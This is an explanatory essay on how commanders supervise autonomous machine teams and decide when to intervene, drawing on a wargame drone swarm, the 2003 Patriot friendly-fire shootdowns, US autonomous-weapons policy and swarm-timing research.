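# Learned policies in teams of autonomous machines, and how commanders can tell when to intervene

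## What a learned team policy is, and what the decision to step in requires

A team of autonomous machines is a group of drones, ground robots, boats or simulated aircraft that carries out a task without a person steering each member. The team policy is the rule or set of rules that determines what each machine does based on what it senses. Engineers can write these rules by hand, or they can have a computer search for rules that score well in simulation, either by trial and error or by a process like natural selection. A policy found by such a search is called a learned policy.

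The appeal is mostly a matter of numbers. A person's attention is limited, and as Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming*, point out, that limit severely restricts control as a team grows. Their survey concerns swarms, which are large teams whose group behaviour arises from local interactions between units. Such behaviour is emergent when neither any unit's rules nor the training reward states it. Armies have started trying swarms in the field: Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced in 2026 that the British Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight uncrewed aircraft. (A swarm doesn't have to run on a learned policy. Hand-written rules can drive one too.)

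The commander sets the team's mission and is responsible for what the team does, while the operator sends commands and watches the team's state. One person may do both jobs. A supervisor is anyone who watches the team and may intervene. An intervention is any act that changes what the team would otherwise do, such as a new order, a correction, a stop, or a takeover, in which a person temporarily replaces the policy's actions with their own. A supervisor can err either by failing to intervene when the team needs it (a miss) or by intervening when it doesn't (a false alarm).

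### From one unit's rule to the team's behaviour

The policy of unit $i$ is a map from its local observation $o_i$ to a probability distribution over the actions open to it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the standard notation:

$$a_i \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)$$

The observation might be a camera image, a battery level and the latest messages from nearby units. The policy might then assign probability 0.7 to "fly north" and 0.3 to "stay", and the unit draws its action from those probabilities. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) uses a more general definition, in which the input is the unit's whole history of observations and actions. A single observation rarely reveals the full situation, and policies that react only to the latest one can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory. Memory also makes units harder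 to supervise, since two drones with the same camera image may act differently because of what they observed or did over the previous ten minutes.

Put the units together and the result is a joint policy. *Submodular Policy Learning for Distributed Task Allocation in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has it as a simple product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{o}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$$

The product form means that each unit draws its action separately, given its own observation. Joint behaviour is the paths, clusters and gaps in coverage that result when the drones run this joint policy in a particular place against a particular opponent. Commanders care about joint behaviour, but the policy specifies only what each unit does.

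Two kinds of search produce most learned team policies. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several units act in a simulator and receive a common reward, and training adjusts their policies towards behaviour that increases it. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) describes centralised training with decentralised execution as the dominant arrangement in current research and lists multi-drone systems among its uses. During training, the program has access to everything in the simulated world. One common version uses that access to fit a critic, a function $Q(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that estimates how much reward will follow when the $N$ units take actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ together in state $s$. It then shifts each unit's policy towards actions that the critic rates highly. At deployment the designers drop the critic, and each unit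 acts on its own local observations, with no central controller. A supervisor in the field therefore cannot simply consult the critic, which was the only component that scored the team as a whole.

Evolutionary search works on whole policies. The program generates many candidate policies, runs each through complete missions, keeps those that score best, recombines and perturbs them, and repeats.

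### A base-defence swarm that learned from a wargame

*The American Way of Swarm* (Schuety and Will, 2018), a master's thesis from December 2018, shows the evolutionary route in unusual detail. It describes a computer wargame, built at the US Naval Postgraduate School, in which 50 small drones search the ground around a military base. The board is a square 7.6 miles on a side, divided into 76 by 76 tiles. The 150 attackers, best pictured as mortar or sniper teams, start from five places and can hit the base from 1.5 miles away. Each successful hit adds 1% to the damage total. The drones are unarmed, but an attacker that a drone detects leaves the board, on the assumption that other friendly forces have dealt with it.

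The drones coordinate roughly as ants do. Each one keeps a heatmap of the board, in which hot tiles are high priorities. A tile cools when a drone searches it and warms again over time. A detection adds a burst of heat to the surrounding tiles, which draws other drones in. On each turn, a drone moves to the hottest tile within reach or sometimes in a random direction.

Schuety and Will wrote this procedure themselves. They left six numbers open, each between 0 and 1, and the search tuned only those.

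| What the number controls | Value after training |
|---|---|
| How often a drone moves at random and ignores the heatmap | 0.208 |
| How fast a tile regains priority over time | 0.252 |
| How strong a signal a detection sends | 0.924 |
| How far that signal spreads | 0.231 |
| How much priority a tile loses after a search | 0.159 |
| How far from the base drones may search | 0.105 |

A genetic algorithm tuned the settings. It began with 100 widely spread settings for the drones and 100 for the attackers, and it played every pairing 20 times. Each attacker setting consisted of six numbers. A drone setting scored well if the base took little damage on average. In the next population, 10% were the top scorers unchanged, 20% combined numbers from two top scorers, 30% were slightly altered top scorers, and 40% were new random settings. The two sides then evolved alternately for 30 generations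 and 780,000 games, which took two days.

Against a fixed set of strong attackers from an earlier training run, average base damage fell from just over 120% to 41%. (The total can pass 100% because the game keeps counting hits.) Schuety and Will report this as a reduction of 78–82%, but that figure is in percentage points, and the relative reduction was about two-thirds. The starting figure was the average of the widely spread initial settings, not the result of a setting chosen by an experienced officer. Picking the best of the first 100 settings brought damage down to 70%, so much of the gain came before any evolution.

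A commander can learn quite a lot from the result, by the standards of learned policies, because each number has a plain meaning. The low search limit keeps the drones close to the base, at about the range from which attackers can shoot, and the strong detection signal means that when one drone finds an attacker, nearby drones will move towards it. Schuety and Will ran a regression on 20 games between the trained drones and the strong attackers, and found that attackers who started in the northwest added nearly three times as much damage as those from the next worst quadrant, probably because the terrain there hides them better. A commander can use that before the mission by putting other defences in the northwest.

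The table is much less useful once the drones are flying. A commander can't use it to predict where the swarm will be in 40 minutes, or to judge whether an odd-looking cluster is a good response or a breakdown. Schuety and Will left three things to future work: a screen for monitoring and overriding the swarm, flights of real drones, and systematic tests of what happens when the game's assumptions are wrong.

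They also explained the numbers only after seeing them, when it is easy to find a plausible reason for a result. They had expected the attackers to hold back some shots, since shooting slows an attacker down and makes it easier to find, but the search pushed the firing rate to its maximum of 1.000, and they then offered a reason. Another attacker number, the share of the force that gathers at one starting point, converged to 0.299 even though the regression found no detectable effect of it on damage (p = 0.935), so convergence alone does not show that a number matters.

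### Why these policies are hard to read

A learned team policy is opaque for four separate reasons: it is usually a mass of numbers, it runs on many units at once, the reward does not specify the behaviour, and the behaviour changes with the opponent and the setting. The wargame swarm almost entirely lacks the first problem, so it is useful for seeing how much trouble the other three cause on their own.

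Most current learned policies are neural networks with thousands or millions of weights, whereas the thesis used six parameters. No single weight represents something like "how far from the base to search". *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) still lists the lack of transparency in learned policies as a critical limitation of the field. Schuety and Will avoided neural networks partly for this reason. They say that when people write more of the structure themselves, decisions are easier to explain, but the search has less room to find something they didn't think of.

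Understanding each unit's rules would not be enough to understand how the team behaves. For example, when two drones approach a gap wide enough for one, one should go while the other waits, and each should be the one to go half the time. If each drone chooses independently with those odds, both go a quarter of the time and both wait a quarter of the time, so the pair fails half the time even though each drone goes as often as it should. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on routing many robots through shared space, makes the general argument and adds a further penalty for whatever each unit cannot observe. *SACHI* (2026) also treats this as the central difficulty of cooperative teams, because the reward depends on what all units do together, but each must act without access to its teammates' observations or intended actions. In the wargame, each drone has its own copy of the heatmap,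 with no master copy, and the copies agree only because the game assumes perfect communication.

The genetic algorithm's reward measured only damage to the base. It did not include staying close to home, flying at random a fifth of the time, or crowding towards a detection. Those habits came out of the search, and someone who knew the reward could not have listed them in advance. Learned behaviour also isn't necessarily good for the reward. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) includes an example in which units that share a goal and observe everything still settle on an inferior joint policy, because no single unit can improve the result by changing alone. A commander who sees a trained team do something strange therefore can't assume that the behaviour helps the team achieve its goal.

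Finally, a policy that people understand in one setting may behave differently in another. The wargame drones trained against attackers of a certain number, speed and range, and Schuety and Will warn that the swarm would not perform as claimed if its designers had underestimated the enemy. Even within the game, the attackers learned to exploit a weakness by striking immediately, when only about 15 of the 50 drones were in the air. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, expect real opponents to go further by jamming communications, feeding machines misleading information and planting malware on them. They conclude that no machine will be able to rely on what it learned beforehand about how others behave.

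These problems need different solutions. A tool that turns a neural network into a readable rule deals with the mass of numbers but may do nothing about the gap in the wall.

### When to step in

At any given minute, a supervisor has to judge whether it is better to leave the team alone or step in, given what they can observe. This doesn't require understanding everything about the team. Kott and Stump describe a version of this trade-off for software agents that defend military computers. An agent's action may break a friendly machine, and the designers have to weigh that risk against the destruction an enemy could cause if the agent does nothing.

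Elementary decision theory gives the trade-off an exact form. Let $p$ be the probability that the team is failing, $L$ the loss that stepping in avoids when it is failing, and $D$ the damage that stepping in does when it isn't. The expected gain from stepping in is $pL - (1-p)D$, which is positive when

$$p > \frac{D}{L+D}$$

With $L = 10$ and $D = 2$, the threshold is 2/12, or about 17%, so the supervisor should step in well before failure is more likely than not. The threshold depends only on the ratio of $L$ to $D$. If failure were a hundred times worse than a needless intervention, the threshold would fall to just under 1%. The supervisor of a team that fails 1% of the time should then intervene constantly or, more sensibly, not let the team run by itself.

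Suppose a team runs for 1,000 minutes, 10 of which are failures, and the supervisor makes a separate decision each minute. This is a simplification, since real failures last a while. If a cue, such as a warning light or a pattern on the map, catches 90% of the failures, it will appear in 9 of the 10 bad minutes. How useful it is depends on how often it also appears in the 990 good ones.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right | Net gain from acting on every alarm |
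|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 9 of 108 (8%) | −108 |
| 4.5% | 45 | 9 of 54 (17%) | 0 |
| 2% | about 20 | 9 of about 29 (31%) | +50 |

If a cue catches nine failures in ten and goes off wrongly in one normal case in ten, a supervisor who acted on every alarm would do more harm than one who never intervened. Only 8% of the alarms would be right, which is below the threshold of 17%. Catching all 10 failures at the same false-alarm rate would raise that share only to 9%, or 10 alarms in 109. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 2% while still catching nine in ten would raise it to about 31%, which is enough to act on.

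The same calculation in odds shows how strong a cue has to be. Before any alarm, the odds of failure are 1 to 99. The threshold of 1/6 corresponds to odds of 1 to 5, so an alarm has to be about 20 times as likely in a failing minute as in a normal one to justify stepping in. An alarm from the poor cue is only 9 times as likely, and one from the better cue is 45 times as likely. An alarm from the poor cue still raises the odds to 1 to 11, and an alarm from a second cue with independent errors then needs to be only 2.2 times as likely under failure to justify stepping in. A supervisor can therefore use the poor cue to decide where to look next, if looking takes little effort.

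This gives a way to value an observation method, meaning any technique that uses a team's movements, records or policy to show a supervisor what the team is doing, will do or would do. (One common kind is the policy summary, a short set of episodes, a diagram or a text that conveys how a policy behaves in general.) For the decision to intervene, a method's value is how much it improves the supervisor's ability to tell failing minutes from normal ones. Even a correct explanation can fail this test. If a supervisor asks why a wargame drone turned north, a correct answer will often be that the northern tile was the hottest on its heatmap. The supervisor then understands the drone better, but the answer is just as true when the swarm is working as when it is chasing a decoy, so it doesn't change the odds that the swarm is failing.

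Hussein and colleagues report that people are less likely to notice automation failures when the automation has been consistently reliable, and they expect the same with a swarm that starts out with steady success. A team that fails in 1% of minutes is reliable enough to produce this complacency in its commander. Hussein and colleagues also cite experiments in which mission performance dropped when people lacked information about the swarm.

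Good discrimination helps less if it comes late. Swarms normally make decisions orders of magnitude faster than people do, and Hussein and colleagues warn that belated human decisions can lower the performance of the whole mission. Delay shrinks $L$. If stepping in would have saved 10 but saves only 5 after a delay, the threshold rises to 29%, and the better cue, at 31%, barely exceeds it. If stepping in saves only 2, the threshold is 50% and the same alarm no longer justifies it. Stepping in saves nothing when jamming cuts the link, and Kott and Stump expect this to make human control impossible often. $D$ can also rise, because a sound command may do extra harm if it reaches a swarm at the wrong moment.

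$L$ also depends on what the supervisor can do instead. Formal models of takeover make this explicit by comparing the person's policy with the machine's. In the wargame, each turn stands for 15 seconds, so a five-hour mission involves up to 60,000 separate drone moves, too many for anyone to take over by hand. Schuety and Will instead proposed that a future operator's screen let the supervisor send the swarm updated intelligence about where to search, or take manual control of particular drones. If many attackers are arriving from the northwest and neither option would stop them, a correct alarm gives the supervisor no reason to intervene in the swarm, though it may be a very good reason to call for other forces.

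## Patriot missile crews in 2003, and what rules now ask commanders to understand

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, Patriot crews destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three people aboard. Patriot's computer classified radar tracks by rules that engineers had written and could read, not by a learned policy, and investigators could later explain what was wrong with the rule that misclassified the Tornado. Nobody stopped either engagement, so a supervisor can fail even when the software is readable.

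John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The engagement logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in more cluttered airspace where objects are much easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode.

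That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because engagements with ballistic missiles were too fast and complex for people to run by hand. The Army was very pleased with the results, but Hawley thought it now trusted automatic mode far too much. In 1992 he wrote a paper on how people fail when they supervise automation, but he couldn't persuade the people who developed the system and its training to be more cautious.

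### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's board of inquiry into the first accident. The Tornado was returning at night from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just started its descent and was at about 18,000 feet.

A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its system picked up the aircraft. The crew's radar display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to engage. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed, and their missile killed both aircrew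 instantly.

The computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The symbol showed the crew the computer's classification, but not how broad the category was.

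The computer had already used the lack of an IFF reply, among other characteristics, to classify the track. A crew that saw the symbol and then noted the missing reply must have taken it as confirmation, but they were partly counting the same evidence twice. The missing reply was also weak evidence. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted form of IFF had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises before the war.

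The board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The aircrew could have followed a procedure for flying with failed IFF only if they had known about the failure. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation as a contributory factor, meaning that the battery was working largely on its own, not that a machine was acting without people.

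US Central Command, which ran the war, also investigated. It attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British list of causes is much longer and includes the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, crew training and the routes planners gave to returning aircraft. The longer list is more convincing because IFF failures were common enough that the rest of the system needed to be able to handle one.

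The crew's one good way to check the symbol was to wait. The board judged that if they had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the symbol had shown a real missile, since it would have been heading for their own position. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

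### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. Hawley writes that units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false report to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the crews to prepare and expected to decide afterwards whether to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which he either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor was a type that uses its own seeker near the end of its flight, and while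 searching for a ballistic missile, the seeker detected the F/A-18 instead.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on Central Command's summary of its investigation. Two F/A-18s were near Karbala, returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. One battery mistook an aircraft for an Iraqi missile and notified the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also identified a missile and judged that it was aimed at the battery and the unit the battery was defending. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

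These accounts conflict on whether the command centre ordered a launch or only told the batteries to get ready, and on whether the radar misread an aircraft or tracked something that wasn't there. Hawley explains how the error happened, whereas the summary did not explain how operators confused a plane with a much faster missile. But Hawley was writing 14 years later and calls his paper a mostly personal story. The accounts also seem to disagree about blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't terminated the engagement after launch, while Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both could be true if the recommendation was not followed.

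If the Post's version is right, the second battery's report should have counted for less than it did, because it was not an independent cue. Two batteries of the same kind, running the same classification logic, are likely to make the same mistake about the same aircraft.

If Hawley's version is right, the safeguard itself failed. Commanders had added a step at which a person could hold fire, but the person at that step did not know what his order would do, and thought he could still choose whether to fire when the system had already decided.

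The Air Force then barred Patriot units from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so this more or less took Patriot out of the war. The Air Force had moved from an intervention threshold that hardly ever stopped the system to one that almost always did. This could have let missiles through, but Hawley notes that, luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot.

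### Why nobody overrode the system

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war. Nine were successful shots at ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board. Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for roughly every 20,000 flights, and almost no operators would have seen it make a serious mistake in their day-to-day work.

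The crews needed a way to tell the two bad engagements, against friendly aircraft, from the nine good ones, against ballistic missiles. Being more suspicious in general would have been at best a marginal improvement. If crews had vetoed every shot, they would have saved two aircraft but let nine ballistic missiles through. That would be a better outcome only if shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as failing to engage a missile, and commanders might disagree about whether it is.

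When the system reported a ballistic missile and a US unit engaged it, the system was right nine times out of ten. The Tornado was the only target engaged as an anti-radiation missile. One case proves very little, and no crew could have known these totals in March 2003. But the RAF board reviewed the classification criteria and also found the anti-radiation missile category too broad for the threat. A crew that knew this would have had reason to be more suspicious of an anti-radiation missile symbol than of a ballistic missile symbol.

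Hawley reports that a series of operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automated logic misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in software upgrades, and the information never reached operator training or standard procedures. Users still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles. Engineers could read the rules and testers knew that the rules sometimes failed, but the operators, who had a minute to decide, knew neither the rules nor their failures. A method that makes a learned policy readable to its designers could leave its operators equally uninformed.

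Poor training made things worse. The Army's board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and described Patriot as too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss and asked for Hawley's study, described the job of a Patriot operator as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He was also concerned about "absolute trust in automation".

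Hawley assigns most of the responsibility to the system's designers and the Army rather than to the crews. The designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether a person could do them. The operators in 2003 largely did what the Army had trained them to do.

There is some disagreement about the remedy. The Defense Science Board described Patriot's operation in 2003 as largely automatic, which would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a sky with about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. In 2007 Hawley welcomed this advice. By 2017 he was less hopeful, and argued that people are so bad at sustained monitoring that to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system is,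 in many respects, unreasonable. (He doesn't oppose automation. Against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, he thinks operators who held on to too much control would be overwhelmed.)

Hawley's later view seems closer to the evidence, at least where more control just means more authority. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders gave themselves more authority by putting the launchers on standby, but the battalion still fired at a false track. The extra step gave the tactical director no new information about whether the missile was real. A later change in training was more promising. Hawley says that instructors now teach trainees to query the system to check its classification, and that training includes incidents like those of 2003. He gives no figures on whether this improves their decisions, and he reports that the same sort of mistake was still occurring in tests of software upgrades,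 particularly when events did not go as planned.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the department revised it in January 2023. According to the Department of Defense, these weapons must be designed to leave the people in charge room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." People who authorise, direct or operate them must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapons must also have shown appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

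For each system, the directive also requires training, doctrine, an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises one of the directive's aims as ensuring that people can intervene if a weapon begins to operate in unintended ways. According to Breaking Defense, Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system.

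On Hawley's account, the F/A-18 engagement would fail the clause on clear procedures, because an order to get ready caused a launch. The Tornado engagement is harder to judge against these requirements. The crew's display was understandable, and any trained operator would have correctly read it as indicating an anti-radiation missile. But the classification was wrong, and the crew had no good way to find that out within a minute. An interface can meet a requirement to be understandable without helping a supervisor distinguish a good engagement from a bad one.

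The requirement for realistic testing might have helped more if "weapon system" was taken to include the crew. Hawley complained in 2007 that the Army had tested the hardware and software more rigorously than the crew's ability to manage them. A good result from testing the machine alone is little evidence that a person would notice its mistakes. A test of the machine and crew together would have to include some wrong classifications and count how many the crew caught.

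*National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to have been published by early October. Until one is, the 2023 version remains the best guide to what the Pentagon requires. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, and it keeps commanders at every level responsible and accountable.

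Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Gallego, 2026). He credited the 2023 directive with procedures to ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and allow for termination. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was particularly worried about unintended harm to Americans and allies. This worry seems reasonable, since Patriot's victims in 2003 were American and British.

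Other US guidance is moving towards a supervisory role for people. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision of the US military's targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes people initiating actions today and envisages future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also acknowledges that the speed of warfare may require completely autonomous systems, and that these raise serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

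These statements don't necessarily conflict, because the official was describing present practice and the doctrine is about the future. But Patriot crews using automatic mode had to monitor a system that initiated its own actions, which Hawley thinks is the job people do worst. If future systems work as the doctrine describes, how well people monitor them will matter far more than the fact that someone is doing it.

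A weapon's formal category may not reveal much about that quality. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. Patriot had the same ambiguity in its switch between automatic and semi-automatic mode. A crew that authorises every shot the computer recommends is formally in semi-automatic mode, but the results will be much like those of automatic mode.

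### How much understanding is enough

None of these rules specifies how much commanders must understand. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, observed that the 2023 directive, like the original, does not clarify "appropriate levels of human judgment". The clause on understandable interfaces also does not specify what an operator should be able to predict, how quickly, or how often the predictions should be right.

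There is a decent argument for leaving the required level of human judgement open. Patriot calls for less of it under a barrage of ballistic missiles than when nearly everything in the sky is friendly, so a fixed rule would be wrong in one of those situations. A single standard for both a missile battery and a swarm of small scouting drones would be even harder to write.

The experience with Patriot suggests that a standard left open tends to end up requiring little in practice. Hawley writes that US air and missile defence systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined it, and in his experience it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. People confidently claimed to meet it when they had little more than "a warm body" at the control station. A rule could let the level of judgement vary with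 the situation and still require evidence that the crew can exercise it.

The Defense Science Board's recommendations after the 2003 accidents are a starting point for a better standard. The board wanted Patriot crews to train on confusing and complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". A commander could turn that into a test by giving a crew a mix of correct and incorrect classifications, without saying which are which, and recording misses and false alarms. Unlike a quiz about how the system works, this would measure how well the crew decides when to intervene. The test would be expensive, and a crew's score would apply only to the kinds of surprise that the testers had thought of.

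Swarms make all of this harder. A person supervising 50 drones has to judge a pattern across the whole group, whereas a Patriot crew judged one track at a time, and the broad criteria behind the symbol were available to anyone who looked for them. The requirement to intervene when a weapon operates in unintended ways is also hard to apply, because nobody specified a learned swarm's formations. An unfamiliar formation is in that sense always unintended, even when it is the best response to the situation.

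Deactivating a team isn't simple either, because even a clear shutdown procedure can have unpredictable effects in the field. An operator can abort a Patriot interceptor in flight with a fairly clear result. But if an operator sends a stop command to 50 drones over a jammed link and only 30 receive it, the other 20 may carry on as a smaller, untested swarm under a policy optimised for 50.

Nobody can recall a drone that has no radio, or otherwise intervene after launch. Reports described such a drone being used in a strike in Ukraine in July 2026. Any limits on where it goes, how long it searches and what it attacks have to be set beforehand. The commander decides only whether to launch, and a better display can't help after that. The Patriot crews lacked the understanding to judge whether one classification was wrong, but a person launching a drone without a radio needs to know how it will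 behave in every situation it might plausibly meet, including those its designers did not expect.

International rules do not yet settle how well commanders need to understand a weapon before they use it, so for now commanders have to decide for themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service, a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want to regulate or ban lethal autonomous weapons on ethical grounds. Governments discuss these weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference meets on 16–20 November 2026. In the United States, a Senate panel has approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

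## Swarm experiments on when a command should be given

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would probably have done better to wait, because the computer's classification would have changed with the aircraft's flight path. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University proposed a different reason to wait for a person steering a robot swarm. A swarm often needs time to settle after a command, and a second command sent too soon can produce a worse result than the same command sent later. They called this neglect benevolence.

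### Why single robots teach the opposite habit

Research on supervising separate robots had mostly assumed that neglect does harm. Its standard measure is neglect tolerance, which Hussein and colleagues define as the time an operator can ignore a robot before its error exceeds a set limit. Suppose a robot can go 60 seconds without attention and each visit takes 15 seconds. The operator can visit four others in that time, and so can supervise five in total. In the lecture slides *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Sycara (2016) calls this total the fan-out and treats it as an upper bound.

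An operator of separate robots should return to each one before it deteriorates, and alarms help with that. In one experiment Sycara describes, operators searched for victims while repairing faulty robots. They repaired faults and found victims sooner when a panel listed every failure than when they had to notice failures themselves.

Responding to an alarm immediately can also cause trouble with a swarm. Even when the alarm correctly indicates that the swarm is heading for the wrong place, the best response may be to wait another ten seconds.

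### The definition, and a worked example

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) formally defines the idea. The definition starts with the swarm's dynamics, a measure of performance such as time to reach a goal, one command, and a set of goal states. A state is neglect benevolent if giving the command in that state leads to worse performance than giving it later. The system exhibits neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state.

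When the measure is time, let $x(s)$ be the swarm's state after it has followed the old command for $s$ seconds, and let $\tau(x)$ be the time it needs to reach the new goal from state $x$ under the new command. The total time is

$$T(s) = s + \tau(x(s))$$

The starting state is neglect benevolent if $T(s) < T(0)$ for some positive $s$, and the best input time is the $s$ that minimizes $T(s)$.

According to Sycara, the group proved that all stable linear time-invariant systems exhibit neglect benevolence. In such a system the rate of change is a fixed linear function of the state and the command, and a constant command always brings the system to rest. The group's formation experiments used consensus control, in which each robot compares itself with its neighbours and moves to reduce the discrepancy. A standard form, with $x_i$ for robot $i$'s position, $r_i$ for its place in the commanded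 formation and $N_i$ for its neighbours, is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = k \sum_{j \in N_i} \big[(x_j - x_i) - (r_j - r_i)\big]$$

As an illustration, suppose three robots are in a line, 10 metres apart, with $k = 0.1$ per second. Each outer robot senses only the middle one. Their current command is to close up to a spacing of 2 metres, but the operator now wants 5 metres. By symmetry the middle robot doesn't move, and the spacing $d$ follows $\dot d = -0.1(d - d^*)$, where $d^*$ is the commanded spacing. The formation is complete when the spacing is within 10 centimetres of 5 metres and stays there.

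| New command given at | Spacing at that moment | Formation complete at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10.0 m | 39.1 s |
| 5 s | 6.9 m | 34.2 s |
| 9.8 s | 5.0 m | 9.8 s |
| 15 s | 3.8 m | 40.0 s |
| 30 s | 2.4 m | 62.6 s |

Waiting helps because a robot's speed is proportional to its distance from the position the current command assigns it. The old command assigns the outer robots positions 3 metres further in than the new one does, so they close up faster under the old command. A well-timed new command reaches them as they pass the right spacing. If the operator had sent it immediately, the spacing would still have been 1.9 metres too wide at 9.8 seconds.

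To meet a 20-second deadline, the operator has to send the command within a narrow window, between about 8.9 and 10.7 seconds. If they wait longer than 14.7 seconds, sending it immediately would have been better.

The same trick explains why neglect benevolence is so general in these systems. Running the old command backwards in time from the new goal traces a path of states. From any of them, the swarm will reach the new goal exactly if the operator waits long enough, whereas under the new command it would approach the goal ever more slowly. But this proves only that waiting helps from some states. If the operator in the example had wanted a spacing of 12 metres, an immediate command would have taken 30 seconds, and waiting ten seconds first would have raised the total to 53. And if the robots moved at a constant speed, waiting would gain nothing even with the 5-metre target.

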